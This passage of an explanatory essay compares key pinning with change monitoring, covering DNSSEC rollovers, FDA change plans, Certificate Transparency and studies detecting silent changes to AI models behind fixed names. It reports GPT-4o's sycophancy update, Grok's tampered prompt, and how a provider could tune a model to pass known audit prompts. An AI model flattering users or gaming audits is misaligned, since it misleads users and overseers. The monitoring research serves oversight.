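Google considers pinning safe only if one organisation runs both ends of the connection. But ICANN, which coordinates internet names, has twice replaced a key stored in software on machines around the world that it does not run.

The domain name system (DNS) translates names, such as a website's, into network addresses. DNSSEC adds signatures to the answers so that nobody can forge them. A resolver, the machine that looks up names for users, can check these signatures along a chain that ends at one key, the root key signing key (KSK). Arends (2026), in *Root KSK Rollover 2026*, calls it "the single trust anchor for the DNSSEC system". Resolvers that check signatures store a copy of this key or its hash, so the key is in effect pinned. A resolver with only an outdated copy rejects genuine answers, and its users can't reach the sites.

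ICANN's procedure resembles the advice to publish a new HPKP pin long before using it. ICANN generates a new key, publishes it beside the old one, later switches to signing with the new key, and then revokes the old one. Some resolvers get the new key through an automatic procedure defined in RFC 5011, in which the resolver receives the new key signed by the old one and starts to trust it after 30 days. Others get it in an ordinary update from the software's maker.

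The 30-day wait protects against misuse of a stolen key. Someone who steals the old key can use it to introduce a key of their own, but resolvers won't trust the new key for a month, which gives the real owner time to notice and revoke the stolen one. The ramp-up period in early drafts of HPKP was a similar delay.

ICANN scheduled the first change for 11 October 2017 and postponed it two weeks beforehand, because data from resolvers suggested that some did not yet trust the new key. CircleID's *A closer look at postponing of root zone KSK rollover decision* (2017) describes the data as a lower bound on what might break. It also says there was no urgent cryptographic or security need to change the key. ICANN's *The recent KSK rollover summary and next steps* (2018) says the signals were confusing and ICANN studied them before it set a new date.

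ICANN changed the key on 11 October 2018. Four days later, ICANN's *First Root KSK Rollover Successfully Completed* (2018) reported minimal disruption. The internet community had agreed beforehand how much harm would justify going back to the old key, and the few problems were far below that level.

The second change took another eight years. ICANN attributes the delay to the pandemic, which forced people to attend the key-signing ceremonies remotely, and to an upgrade of the secure hardware that holds the key, which required generating a new key. ICANN published the new key on 11 January 2025. By July 2026, more than 95% of the resolvers that report which keys they trust had adopted it.

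ICANN switched to the new key on 11 October 2026, as planned. On 15 October it announced that the change was complete but that it was assessing reports of some affected systems, according to *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from JPRS, the registry for Japan's .jp domain. ICANN plans to revoke the old key on 11 January 2027.

The known failures were scattered. Domain Brief's *Der Schlüsselwechsel der Root-Zone ist ohne größere bekannte Störungen angelaufen*, a German newsletter article, found no major outages in the first days, but it cited an administrator who reported that mail servers on Ubuntu 22.04 or older could no longer look up signed domains and emails had piled up. It added that resolvers may keep the old key list for up to two days, so some failures would appear late.

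In *ASUS missed the key*, one user, Niiranen (2026), traced such a failure to a year-old ASUS router running the maker's latest software, dated 31 August 2026. The router trusted only the old root key, so it rejected correct answers. Reddit's main page loaded, but its images did not because they come from other domain names. Two unrelated websites failed completely. Google's and Cloudflare's resolvers handled all the same names. Volunteers who maintain an alternative version of ASUS's software had added the new key in February.

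The router's DNS program does not follow the automatic procedure. Its maintainer relies on software updates to deliver new root keys, but ASUS had sent out updates without the key. Niiranen had turned on DNSSEC checking, which is off by default in the public code related to ASUS's software. The fault may therefore affect few customers, though nobody has published a count.

The two changes show that people can replace a pinned key on machines they don't control, given a long overlap, a standard procedure and some way to see who is ready. The changes are weaker evidence about emergencies. Resolvers had 21 months to add the new key in 2025 and 2026, and a fully updated router still failed to add it. ICANN would not have that long if someone stole the root key. The postponement in 2017 did little harm only because the old key was still safe.

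Long gaps between changes probably make such failures more likely, since a manufacturer can sell a router and stop supporting it without ever having to replace its key. ICANN plans to switch next to a different type of key, and its *Proposed Root KSK Algorithm Rollover* (2026) would keep the old and new keys in service together for about two years. Domain Brief reports that ICANN intends to generate the new key in 2027 and phase out the old one in 2029.

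### Changes that a regulator approves in advance

Medical regulators have faced the same conflict with AI software that reads scans or monitors patients. The first such products that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allowed on the market were typically "locked", meaning that the algorithm always gave the same result for the same input and did not change with use. The FDA had reviewed that exact algorithm, so a manufacturer generally needed another review if it retrained the algorithm in a way that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness.

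In *Science* in December 2019, Boris Babic and three co-authors called this the "update problem" and argued against locking. Much of a learning system's value comes from improving with new data, which a locked version can't do. A locked algorithm can also become less accurate as a hospital's patients, scanners and treatments change.

The FDA had proposed an alternative that April, and Congress wrote a version of it into law in December 2022. A manufacturer can now submit a predetermined change control plan with its application. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the planned changes without a new submission for each one. Under FDA guidance from December 2024, a plan should have three parts: a description of the changes, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. The protocol covers the data, the retraining, the tests each change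 must pass before it can go ahead, the pass marks for those tests, and how updates will reach users.

In an example from the FDA's 2019 proposal, a manufacturer sells software that sounds an alarm when an intensive-care patient becomes unstable, and its plan allows retraining to reduce false alarms. A new version that gives fewer false alarms and still detects as many real emergencies falls within the plan. If the manufacturer also wants to advertise that the software can predict instability 15 minutes ahead, it has to go back to the FDA, because the plan does not cover that claim.

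The plan therefore lets the version change but fixes the rule for replacing it. TUF's root file similarly sets out who must sign its successor. But a TUF client checks only who approved a change, while a medical plan also specifies what kind of change is acceptable and which tests it must pass. An airline could write a similar plan for its agent, which might, for example, let staff install a new filter the same day if it passes tests on a fixed set of refund conversations.

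The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has a narrower provision. Providers of high-risk AI systems must put them through a conformity assessment, a check against the Act's requirements, and repeat it after a "substantial modification". The Act defines this as a change that the provider had not foreseen or planned in the first assessment and that affects the system's compliance or changes its intended purpose. For systems that keep learning after they go on sale, changes do not count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance, at the first assessment, and described them in the technical documentation. A customer-service agent would normally fall outside the high-risk category, so an airline would adopt such a plan by choice.

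Such plans work best for improvements that the manufacturer can predict. A safety patch usually fixes a fault that nobody foresaw, so the plan may not cover it. The FDA deals with part of this problem separately. Under its 2017 guidance on software changes, a change made solely to strengthen a device's cybersecurity, with no other effect on the device, probably needs no new submission. There is no such exemption for fixing a fault in the model's medical judgement, and a repair outside the plan can require a full review. Babic and his co-authors had doubted for a related reason that regulators should put much effort into specifying future changes. They wanted regulators to concentrate on continuously monitoring how the software performs on real patients, because that can reveal a fault whether or not anyone has changed the code.

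## The case for monitoring changes, and what a model name guarantees

The monitoring that Babic and his co-authors preferred has a precedent on the web. When Google gave up HPKP, Palmer advised site owners to rely on Certificate Transparency. Under that system, any trusted CA can still issue a certificate for any site, but it has to do so in public. An operator who takes this approach to AI lets changes through, looks for them and reacts to the bad ones.

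### How certificate logs work

A certificate log is a public list. Its operator can add entries, but cannot alter or remove one without leaving evidence that others can find. A certificate for the airline's website passes through five steps:

1. The CA sends a draft of the certificate to several logs, which different organisations run.
2. Each log's operator returns a signed timestamp, which is a promise to publish the entry within a set period, usually 24 hours.
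3. The CA puts the timestamps into the certificate and signs it.
4. The visitor's browser checks the timestamps with the log operators' public keys, which it carries, and rejects a certificate that lacks them. Chrome began to require this for new certificates in 2018.
5. The airline, or a service it subscribes to, reads the new entries in the logs and looks for certificates in the airline's name that it did not request.

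The evidence against tampering comes from hashes. The log's operator hashes each certificate, hashes the results together in pairs, and repeats this until one hash is left, called the root. For four certificates the root is

R = H( H(H(c₁), H(c₂)), H(H(c₃), H(c₄)) )

The operator signs R and publishes it. If anyone alters, removes or reorders a certificate, R changes. To prove that c₃ is in the log, the operator supplies H(c₄) and H(H(c₁), H(c₂)), and anyone who has c₃ can then compute R and compare it with the signed value. Such a proof takes about log₂ n hashes for a log of n certificates, so 30 are enough for a billion. A similar proof shows that today's log still contains everything in yesterday's. An operator could try to show different lists to different people, so watchers also compare the signed roots they received.

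If browsers had required proof of logging in 2011, the DigiNotar intruder would have had to publish the false Google certificate for it to work, and Google could have seen it within about a day. Without logs, the attack went unreported for about three weeks.

Mistakes are also easier to repair than under HPKP. Palmer recommended a header called Expect-CT, which let a site ask browsers to require proof of logging before they required it of every site. If the proof was faulty, the site's server could send new timestamps with the existing certificate, so the owner did not have to search for a particular old key the way Smashing Magazine did.

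### The objections of 2017

The main objection in the replies to Palmer was that a log helps only after the attack has begun. One respondent broke down the delay. If an attacker obtains a false certificate, visitors stay exposed for

T = a + b + c

where a is the time until the owner's monitoring service sends an alert, b is the time the owner needs to reach the CA (or the Chrome team, if the CA itself is dishonest), and c is the time until browsers learn to reject the certificate. With a correct pin, T is zero for anyone whose browser has already stored it. The respondent added that the work is manual and may never happen for a site with poor monitoring.

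jbash, who had asked Google to give pinning more time, thought that logs suited large public services and did almost nothing for small ones, since "nobody is going to audit the log for www.podunk.com". Even someone who did look might not know whether an entry was an attack or merely looked odd, or what to do about it. Rick Byers, who also took part in the discussion, asked where Google could send people for advice on suspicious entries, having found none in the project's list of frequently asked questions.

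Another participant, Phillip Hallam-Baker, pointed out that pinning lets a site restrict which CAs browsers accept for it, and that logging does not replace this. Ryan Sleevi, a co-author of the HPKP standard, replied that letting sites make that choice was not a valuable goal for the web and harmed users, because the choice of trusted CAs belongs to browser and operating system makers.

The objection about delay is correct, and it matters most to people like the Gmail users in Iran, because a day of interception may be enough to harm them. The objection about small sites is only partly right. Outsiders can search a public log for a CA's mistakes without waiting for each victim to look, and a browser maker that removes a bad CA protects every site, including those nobody watches. An attacker also has to leave permanent evidence to use a false certificate.

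Monitoring on the web depends on browsers rejecting unlogged certificates and on anyone being able to read the logs. Customers of AI providers have neither safeguard. Their programs accept whatever the provider serves under the model's name, so the value of monitoring depends on what that name guarantees.

### What a provider promises about a name

Anthropic promises that the weights and configuration behind a model ID will stay the same for as long as the ID exists, and that any updated version will get a new ID. The promise does not cover the request router, the safety classifiers or the sampling logic. Anthropic says that changes to this infrastructure occasionally cause "minor differences in observable behavior", and that an infrastructure update is the most likely cause if a customer notices an unexpected change under a stable ID.

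Some of these differences have been significant. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) reports that infrastructure faults at Anthropic in 2025 degraded Claude's answers for weeks before anyone found them, and affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at their peak. Providers also make deliberate changes. *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) reports that Anthropic put Claude Fable 5 back into service on 1 July 2026 with the same weights but a new safety filter. An airline that had pinned the model would still have got the new filter, which could usefully block attackers but could also block passengers.

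Facchini examined the public documents and contracts of five model providers and one hosting company. Four of them offer fixed version names, but only Anthropic promises without restrictions that the model behind a name will stay the same. OpenAI says that it changes its infrastructure a few times a year and that this can alter the output of an unchanged model. Google announced in its changelog on 8 October 2026 that requests for gemini-3.7-flash would now go to gemini-3.8-flash. Customers whose programs specified version 3.7 were then using 3.8, and nothing in the model's responses disclosed the change.

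OpenAI attaches a code called system_fingerprint to responses to identify the configuration that produced them. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, collected 69,600 observations of this code for six model names over two months. They concluded that none of the names, including those of dated snapshots, was stable enough to identify one system.

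Let r(i; c) be the configuration that a request for the name i reaches in circumstances c, such as a certain date, region or account type. They call the name stable over a set of circumstances C if r(i; c) is the same for every c in C. A safety test run in some circumstances is evidence about others only if the name is stable across both. Customers cannot see r directly, so the fingerprint serves as a rough substitute. It may change because OpenAI moved the model to different machines, even if users would notice no difference. The result therefore shows that a dated name does not fix the whole system, but it does not show how much behaviour changes.

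In April 2025, an update made GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, unusually eager to agree with its users, and OpenAI withdrew the update within four days. The model's name stayed the same throughout. Ristea and Mavroudis note that users could not tell which version they were talking to, and that researchers who had tested the model a few days earlier could not know whether their results still applied.

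### One snapshot, tested a year apart

To measure how far behaviour moves under a fixed name, somebody has to run the same test twice with a long interval. Facchini did this with a simulated venture-capital fund. A language model read a pitch for a start-up and a short profile of its founder, then decided whether to invest and how many euros. The pitch stayed the same. The founder's profile varied by gender, by one of six origins that the name suggested, and by university. With three names for each combination of gender and origin, two levels of university prestige and three countries of study, there were

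2 × 6 × 3 × 2 × 3 = 216

profiles. Each model judged each profile 25 times, which makes 5,400 calls. Facchini ran the test in September 2025, in September 2026 and again five weeks later, when the models also judged five further pitches. The total came to 248,400 calls over 13 months.

By the second round, two of the four models from the first round had been retired, and the hosting company had withdrawn a third from the service that Facchini used. Only OpenAI's snapshot gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 was still available under the same name. The prompts in both rounds were byte-for-byte identical.

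Facchini expressed each bias as Cohen's d, which is the difference between two groups' average investments divided by the standard deviation of the amounts. By convention, 0.2 counts as a small effect. These are five of the nine effects for the OpenAI snapshot:

| Founder's characteristic | September 2025 | September 2026 | October 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Elite university, compared with others | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
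| French name, compared with White American | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.07 |
| University in China, compared with the US | −0.24 | −0.10 | −0.03 |
| University in Britain, compared with the US | −0.14 | −0.03 | −0.05 |
| Woman, compared with man | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.18 |

After a year, the model still favoured graduates of elite universities, but by about 13,000 euros instead of 17,000, and it no longer favoured French names. A joint test of all nine effects gave p = 0.005, so if the underlying effects had stayed the same, a difference at least this large would arise by chance about once in 200 times.

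The evidence for any single change is weaker. The French result rests on six names, and a different six might have produced a different result. When Facchini allowed for this and for testing nine effects at once, none of the nine changes was significant by itself. The October repeat strengthens the evidence because it showed no detectable change in the five weeks since September. The elite-university and French-name effects changed at least four times as much over the year as over those five weeks.

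Another reason for caution is that the program used in 2025 did not record which model had answered. OpenAI's usage records no longer go back that far, so only the program's own code shows that it called this snapshot. Facchini also settled on the hypothesis after collecting the first two rounds of data. Results can also shift a lot in a short time. Claude Fable 5.1's preference for elite universities rose from 0.71 to 0.88 in five weeks under an unchanged name, and GPT-5.6 Sol's rose from 0.27 to 0.42 between the first and second halves of a single run. With only one repeat per model, Facchini could not tell whether Claude's rise was a real change or noise.

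The study therefore gives fair evidence that a dated snapshot's pattern of answers changed within a year, but no evidence about why. OpenAI may have altered the serving layer or replaced the model, and an outside observer could not tell which. For the airline, the size of the change matters more than the cause. A one-fifth drop in the bias towards elite graduates would not break most applications, but it could invalidate a fairness audit that reported a figure for that bias.

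Replacing retired models made old audits misleading in another way. DeepSeek's earlier model gave funded founders from elite universities about 30,000 euros more than other funded founders. Its successor reduced this gap to 9,000 euros but increased elite graduates' advantage in the funding rate from 7 to 33 percentage points. An operator who monitored only the amounts would have reported that the bias had shrunk.

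Facchini could compare promised notice with actual notice for two models. Mistral retired mistral-large-2411 in May 2026, and OpenAI plans to shut down gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 in January 2027. Each company promised six months' notice but gave about three, and OpenAI gave no reason. None of the six companies' contracts guaranteed that a model would stay stable or that customers would be told of changes in advance. Facchini coded the documents alone, with help from a language model. Large customers may also have negotiated better terms in private.

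### Seven weeks of Claude Sonnet 4.6

Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, found a faster change while studying how far the form of a question alters a model's answer. The main study put 20 moral dilemmas to ten models in 1.35 million trials. A consistent model should give the same verdict whichever option comes first, and should answer yes to "do you approve?" when it answers no to "do you oppose?".

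In a separate check, Huang compared Claude Sonnet 4.6's answers to matched questions in June and August 2026, under the same identifier and with its reasoning mode off. On a scale from −1 to 1, the effect of the options' order roughly halved, from −0.176 to −0.091. The effect of swapping "approve" for "oppose" was −0.273 both times. An operator who had tracked only the second measure would have concluded that the model had not changed.

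Two other changes would be easier for a customer to notice. The model began to refuse two dilemmas about veterinary medicine. And when Huang asked it to reason with low effort, it wrote out some reasoning in 59% of attempts in June but in none in August. If the airline's agent had relied on that reasoning to check the refund rules, it would have lost the check without any change to the settings. At the highest effort, the model still wrote about 80% as much reasoning as before. Huang suspects that the provider changed its rule for when the model reasons, not the model's ability, and found no announcement of any of these changes.

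The comparison is small, with 768 trials in 11 matched groups. The order effect also fell in two larger comparisons, by 41% to 48%, but Huang does not regard the size of the fall as precisely measured. The questions also went through Anthropic's command-line program, which adds its own text. Huang checked that this text had changed only in its dates and version numbers, which the model can read. To gauge ordinary variation, Huang sent identical prompts to two other Claude models two to four weeks apart, and 97.5% and 98.8% of the answers agreed. The figure for GPT-5.6 Luna was only 85.6%, so a difference that would be suspicious in one model can be normal in another. These results do not identify the cause. A change in the serving layer could explain everything Huang saw, so Anthropic may have kept its promise about the weights throughout.

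Huang advises researchers who combine data from different dates to first repeat some of the old questions and report how much the answers have changed. An operator can do the same with prompts and answers saved from the day it approved the model.

### Whether outsiders can check the served model

Customers could worry less about drift if they could confirm that the system answering today is the one the provider tested for safety. Abraham and Bucknall looked for a way to do this at nine companies that sell access to their own models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. They scored each company on up to 29 questions, using only public documents and ordinary access to the models.

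| What an outsider can find | Providers, of 9 |
| --- | --- |
| Model names with a version or date | 9 |
| Safety test results with figures | 7 |
| Instructions for pinning a snapshot | 5 |
| A central list of which snapshot each alias now points to | 2 |
| Safety tests that name the exact snapshot tested | 1 |
| A usage policy tied to a particular model version | 0 |
| A way to verify that the served system is the tested one | 0 |

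Most of these companies test their models and publish the results, but they don't link the results to the service customers use. OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5, for example, gives scores for systems called gpt-5-thinking and gpt-5-main, while customers call a snapshot named gpt-5-2025-08-07. The report does not state which snapshot received the scores. Only Anthropic names the snapshot it tested, but some of its figures for dangerous abilities are the highest from several internal versions, including versions without safeguards. The model name in a response is also only the provider's statement about what produced that response.

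The service can also differ between sellers. Microsoft's Azure cloud adds a content filter to OpenAI's models by default, and customers who buy directly from OpenAI do not get that filter. Hosting companies may also round a model's weights to save memory, which can affect the answers. Of seven hosting companies in the study, only Together AI disclosed how far it had rounded the weights of each model.

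One person did the scoring, and a co-author checked the evidence without rescoring. The subject is also easy to get wrong. One passage in the paper gives claude-sonnet-4-6 as an example of an alias, though Anthropic's documentation describes it as a fixed snapshot. The zeros are more reliable than the totals because the two authors searched for counterexamples before accepting any zero.

Replicate, the hosting company that identifies each deployment by a hash of its contents, shows that a stronger link between a model's name and the model itself is possible. It also keeps old versions available under their hashes, so a customer can send the same question to both the tested and current versions and compare the answers. The customer still has to trust Replicate to run the version that the hash identifies. Ristea and Mavroudis suggest addressing this with cryptographic attestation inside the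 provider's data centre, where the hardware would sign a statement of what it is running. That would do for a model roughly what a log's signed timestamp does for a certificate, but only if the provider agreed to install it.

Until then, Abraham and Bucknall want regulators to say which changes a provider must act on. Laws such as the EU's AI Act refer to "substantial" changes without defining them for most parts of a deployed system. The two authors propose three triggers instead:

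- A capability trigger applies when a model's benchmark scores move by more than a set amount, when it becomes much more or less likely to refuse a fixed list of unsafe requests, or when it gains a dangerous ability. The provider would have to repeat the full safety evaluation.
- A drift trigger applies when the answers to a large fixed set of prompts move beyond a threshold. The provider would have to update its documentation.
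- A component trigger applies when the provider changes a part of the system around the weights, such as a system prompt, classifier, router or tool. The provider would have to record the change publicly within a set time.

The component trigger is the closest of these to Certificate Transparency, and it covers the serving-layer changes that a snapshot's name doesn't rule out. But it would be harder to enforce. A browser rejects a certificate without proof of logging, whereas the airline's program would keep using a model whose provider had forgotten to record a new filter. The drift trigger would catch some omissions, but a provider could tune its model to the known prompts. Abraham and Bucknall suggest changing the prompts regularly or letting approved outsiders keep some of them secret. Their thresholds are only illustrations, so someone would still have to set the actual ones.

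Outsiders would also need permission to test the models. Six of the nine providers have terms that forbid benchmarking or that restrict competitors in ways that might cover it. Cohere, which had the highest percentage score for openness in the study, forbids using its service for benchmarking. The airline is unlikely to be penalized for testing its own agent, but an independent group that monitored every provider, as monitoring services do with certificate logs, might lose its access. Abraham and Bucknall therefore propose a legal exemption for benchmarking done in good faith for research or oversight.

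### How to detect a changed model through its API

Customers can check for changes themselves by regularly sending the same inputs and comparing the outputs. But models answer partly at random, so a different answer doesn't prove that anything has changed, and repeating a long test every day is expensive. Chauvin and colleagues found a way around both problems.

At each step a model gives every possible next token a score. If token i has the score zᵢ, the model picks it with probability

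pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

T is the temperature, which controls how random the choice is. As T falls towards zero, the token with the highest score takes nearly all the probability, and the model gives the same answer every time. A small change to the model usually leaves that token on top, so the customer sees no difference. But if two tokens tie for the highest score, each keeps a probability of about one half. Even a tiny change to the weights can then break the tie, and an answer that used to vary becomes constant. Chauvin and colleagues call the inputs that produce such ties border inputs. Exact ties are common in practice because computers round the scores and small irregularities arise when a model runs, though in theory they should be almost impossible.

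For the airline, the test would work like this:

1. It sends many very short random inputs to the model at the lowest temperature, three times each, and keeps five that produce more than one first token.
2. It sends each of those five another 50 times and stores the results as a reference.
3. At each later check it sends each of the five inputs three times, which makes 15 requests.
4. For each input it measures the distance between the reference frequencies p and the new ones q, D = ½ Σ |pᵢ − qᵢ|, and averages D over the five.
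5. If the average is above a threshold, it raises an alarm.

At GPT-4.1's prices, an hourly check would cost $2.20 a year. The best competing method that also needed only the model's answers cost $67 a year and was slightly less accurate.

Chauvin and colleagues measured the test's accuracy on nine small open models, which they altered by extra training, by deleting some of the weights or by adding noise. The test's ROC AUC was 0.9, meaning that it gives a randomly chosen altered model a larger distance than a randomly chosen unaltered one 90% of the time. After a single step of extra training, about the smallest change anyone would make, the ROC AUC was still 0.87.

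How many false alarms this produces depends on the threshold. Chauvin and colleagues give a bound for the simplest version of the test, which uses one input and raises an alarm if a token turns up in only one of the two sets of answers. With k equally likely tokens, n₁ reference answers and n₂ new ones, the chance of a false alarm is at most

k(1 − 1/k)^n₁ + k(1 − 1/k)^n₂

For two tokens, 50 reference answers and three new ones, this comes to 25%, nearly all of it from the second term, because three answers will often agree by chance. A single input is therefore useless for hourly checks.

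Using five inputs prevents most false alarms. If the airline raises an alarm only when each of the five inputs gives the same answer three times, the chance of a false alarm at each check is (1/4)⁵, or 1 in 1,024. With hourly checks, that means about nine false alarms a year. Waiting for two such results in a row reduces this to about one in 120 years, but adds an hour's delay. These figures assume that the two possible tokens for each input are equally likely. If one token appears 80% of the time, three answers to one input agree 52% of the time, and the chance of a false alarm at each check rises to nearly 4%, or almost one a day. The airline should therefore choose inputs with close to even splits and measure the false alarms for a few weeks before relying on the test.

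Chauvin and colleagues also ran the test on real services. They checked 53 endpoints, each a particular model at a particular host, once a day for 23 days, and counted a change only if it lasted at least four days. Eight endpoints changed. One change is confirmed in Together AI's public changelog, which shows that the company had redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different one with 14 billion. The changelog may also explain two others. The other five could be silent updates or false alarms, and nobody outside the hosts can tell which.

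The test has gaps that matter to an airline. The researchers found border inputs at 78% of the 131 endpoints they searched. They could not run the test on two that hid the model's reasoning, because they could not see the first token. The test works best at a temperature of zero, which customers can no longer set on the newest version of Anthropic's interface. If the provider tightened the filter that screens passengers' messages, the test would probably miss the change, because its short random inputs are unlikely to trigger a safety filter. Ristea and Mavroudis add that a provider who wanted to hide a change could tune the new system to give the old answers to the inputs it expected the test to use.

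A customer who has a copy of the model can use a different test, which *API-TAIL* (2026) describes for open-weight models served by a hosting company. The customer collects 200 responses and uses its own copy to score how untypical each one is of the genuine model. It then counts the responses that score more than three standard deviations above normal, and raises an alarm if the count exceeds a threshold τ. To set τ, the customer simulates honest services under every configuration it considers acceptable. For each configuration, it finds the count that 95% of honest audits do not exceed, and it sets τ to the largest of these counts. The chance of a false alarm is then at most 5% per audit, provided the honest host uses one of those configurations. Scoring takes two to eight minutes on one graphics processor. An airline that ran the audit every week should still expect up to two or three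 false alarms a year.

Both tests can tell the airline that the model has changed, but not whether its passengers are worse off. For that it needs to replay realistic conversations, and this takes far more data. Suppose the agent wrongly refuses 5% of refund requests and a change doubles that to 10%. To have an 80% chance of noticing, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the airline needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.90) / 0.05² ≈ 430

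conversations from before the change and as many from after it. A sensible arrangement is to run the cheap test every hour and the expensive one after an alarm, with an occasional full replay to catch changes in filters that the cheap test misses.

The airline is less able to act on a bad result than a website owner, who can have a false certificate revoked. If the fault is in the provider's serving layer, the airline can report it but cannot restore the old layer. Going back to an earlier snapshot may not help, since that snapshot may run behind the same filters and routers. The last delay in the certificate formula, c, then lasts until the provider acts, unless the airline has a second provider ready or can hand refund requests to its staff.

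## Whether delayed fixes or unreviewed changes do more harm

The airline can delay each update to the parts of the agent it controls, which can keep some bad changes from ever reaching its passengers. The delay also holds up repairs, and the four positions differ mainly on whether bad changes or late repairs do more harm.

### A break-even calculation

Suppose the airline waits d days after each release before it installs anything. The wait helps if a supplier releases a bad change, by mistake or because of an attack, and then withdraws it before the d days are over. It hurts if the release is an urgent fix, because the airline lives with a known flaw for d days longer. Waiting pays if

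B × s × H > F × d × h

B is the number of bad changes a year, s is the share of them caught during the wait, and H is the harm each one would do. F is the number of urgent fixes a year, and h is the harm from each day that a fix is delayed.

In this invented example, the airline expects two bad changes a year, each costing 100,000 euros, and would catch 60% of them by waiting before it updates. It also expects six urgent fixes a year, and each day without one costs 5,000 euros. In thousands of euros, waiting d days saves 2 × 0.6 × 100 = 120 a year and costs 6 × d × 5 = 30d, so it loses money when d is more than four. Holding every update for 14 days would cost 420,000 euros a year in delayed fixes. If the airline lets urgent fixes through after two days, that cost falls to 60,000 euros, however long the other updates wait.

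The break-even point can also be written as

d = s × (B / F) × (H / h) = 0.6 × (2 / 6) × (100 / 5) = 4

In this form, the airline needs to judge how many days without a fix would be as bad as one bad change (20 in the example), but it doesn't need to put a price on either kind of harm.

### When a longer wait catches more

A longer wait should let people catch more bad changes, but each extra day probably adds less than the one before, because people tend to notice obvious faults early. Here is the same example with the share of bad changes caught rising over time. These shares are also invented.

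| Wait | Share caught | Saved per year | Cost per year | Net |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 day | 40% | 80 | 30 | 50 |
| 2 days | 50% | 100 | 60 | 40 |
| 4 days | 60% | 120 | 120 | 0 |
| 7 days | 70% | 140 | 210 | −70 |
| 14 days | 75% | 150 | 420 | −270 |

One day is the best of these waits. Four days is a poor target because the airline gains nothing by waiting that long. Each extra day costs 30, and bad changes would cost 200 a year in total, so an extra day is worth it only if it raises the share of bad changes caught by at least 15 percentage points.

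A separate path for urgent fixes improves the result. If ordinary updates wait 14 days and urgent fixes wait two, the airline saves 150 and loses 60, for a net gain of 90. But an attacker can label a malicious release as an urgent fix. If every bad change carried that label, the airline would have only two days' protection. It would then save 100 instead of 150, and its net gain would fall to 40.

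The airline could also let urgent fixes through at once, but then every bad change labeled urgent would get through too. If u is the share of bad changes with that label, the net gain is 150 × (1 − u) with no wait for urgent fixes and 90 − 50u with a two-day wait. The two are equal at u = 0.6, so with these numbers the airline should make urgent fixes wait only if it expects more than 60% of bad changes to be labeled urgent.

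A supplier can also fail to mark an urgent fix as urgent. If this happens to one of the six fixes, that fix waits 14 days, and the yearly harm under the two-day path doubles from 60 to 120.

### Four bad updates

Delaying an update avoids a bad change only if the change is withdrawn before the delay ends. In four well-known cases, the bad change stayed live for between 78 minutes and a month.

The shortest incident did the most visible damage. CrowdStrike makes security software that companies install on their computers. Its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) records that it sent out a data file with new detection rules at 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, and that Windows machines crashed when they loaded it. CrowdStrike withdrew the file at 05:27. By then it had reached about 8.5 million machines, according to a Microsoft estimate in TechTarget's *CrowdStrike*, and disrupted hospitals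 and airlines. Withdrawing the file did not fix machines that had already crashed, and it took until 29 July to get about 99% of the Windows installations of CrowdStrike's software back online.

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a mismatch between the definition for this kind of rule, which listed 21 inputs, and the program on each machine, which supplied only 20. Earlier rules accepted any value for the 21st input, so the program never had to read it. One of the rules sent on 19 July checked that input, so the program tried to read memory beyond the end of its data. The company's checking tool had approved the rule because it was also written for 21 inputs.

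CrowdStrike's customers could already choose to stay one or two versions behind on the program itself. That setting did not cover the rule files, which CrowdStrike sent by a faster route to deliver new detections quickly. A company that strictly pinned the program still received the faulty file.

xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, had trouble with its model's instructions at least twice in 2025. Gizmodo quotes the company's statement that someone made an unauthorised change to Grok's prompt on the social network X at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May. The new text told Grok to give a particular answer on a political topic, and it began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. By the next evening xAI had reversed the change. The company did have a review process for prompts, but whoever made the edit had bypassed it, as Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI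 Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) reports. According to The Decoder (2025), xAI had given the same explanation for an incident in February.

IT-Online reports that after the May incident, xAI promised further checks on prompt changes and began publishing its prompts for public review. Less than two months later, at about 11 p.m. on 7 July, an update to other code in the system brought back old instructions about how Grok should read users' posts, according to xAI's account in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. The instructions were live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the bot. Because they came in through code, a check on prompt edits alone might not have caught them.

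OpenAI's overly agreeable version of GPT-4o lasted longer, partly because nothing crashed. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the rollout began on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. OpenAI watched the model for two days and concluded on Sunday that it was misbehaving. Late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, which quickly reduced the problem. On Monday it began restoring the earlier model, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

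The update combined several changes that had each looked good separately. One rewarded the model in training for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main training signal, which had limited flattery. The model did well in OpenAI's tests, and users in a small trial liked it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and launched the model.

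The faults in Anthropic's serving layer lasted longest. The first ran from 5 August to 4 September 2025, according to Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025). It affected a small percentage of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 until 29 August, when it became more common. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) identifies it as a routing error that peaked at 16% of requests during a single hour on 31 August. Two more faults overlapped with it. Wrongly configured servers corrupted the output of three models for up to nine days, and a fault in a compiler, the software that translates the model's code for a particular chip, affected Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks. Anthropic runs Claude on three types of chip, and the symptoms differed between them, so users' complaints did not indicate any one cause.

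| Bad change | Time live | Wait that would have avoided it | Could customers have waited? |
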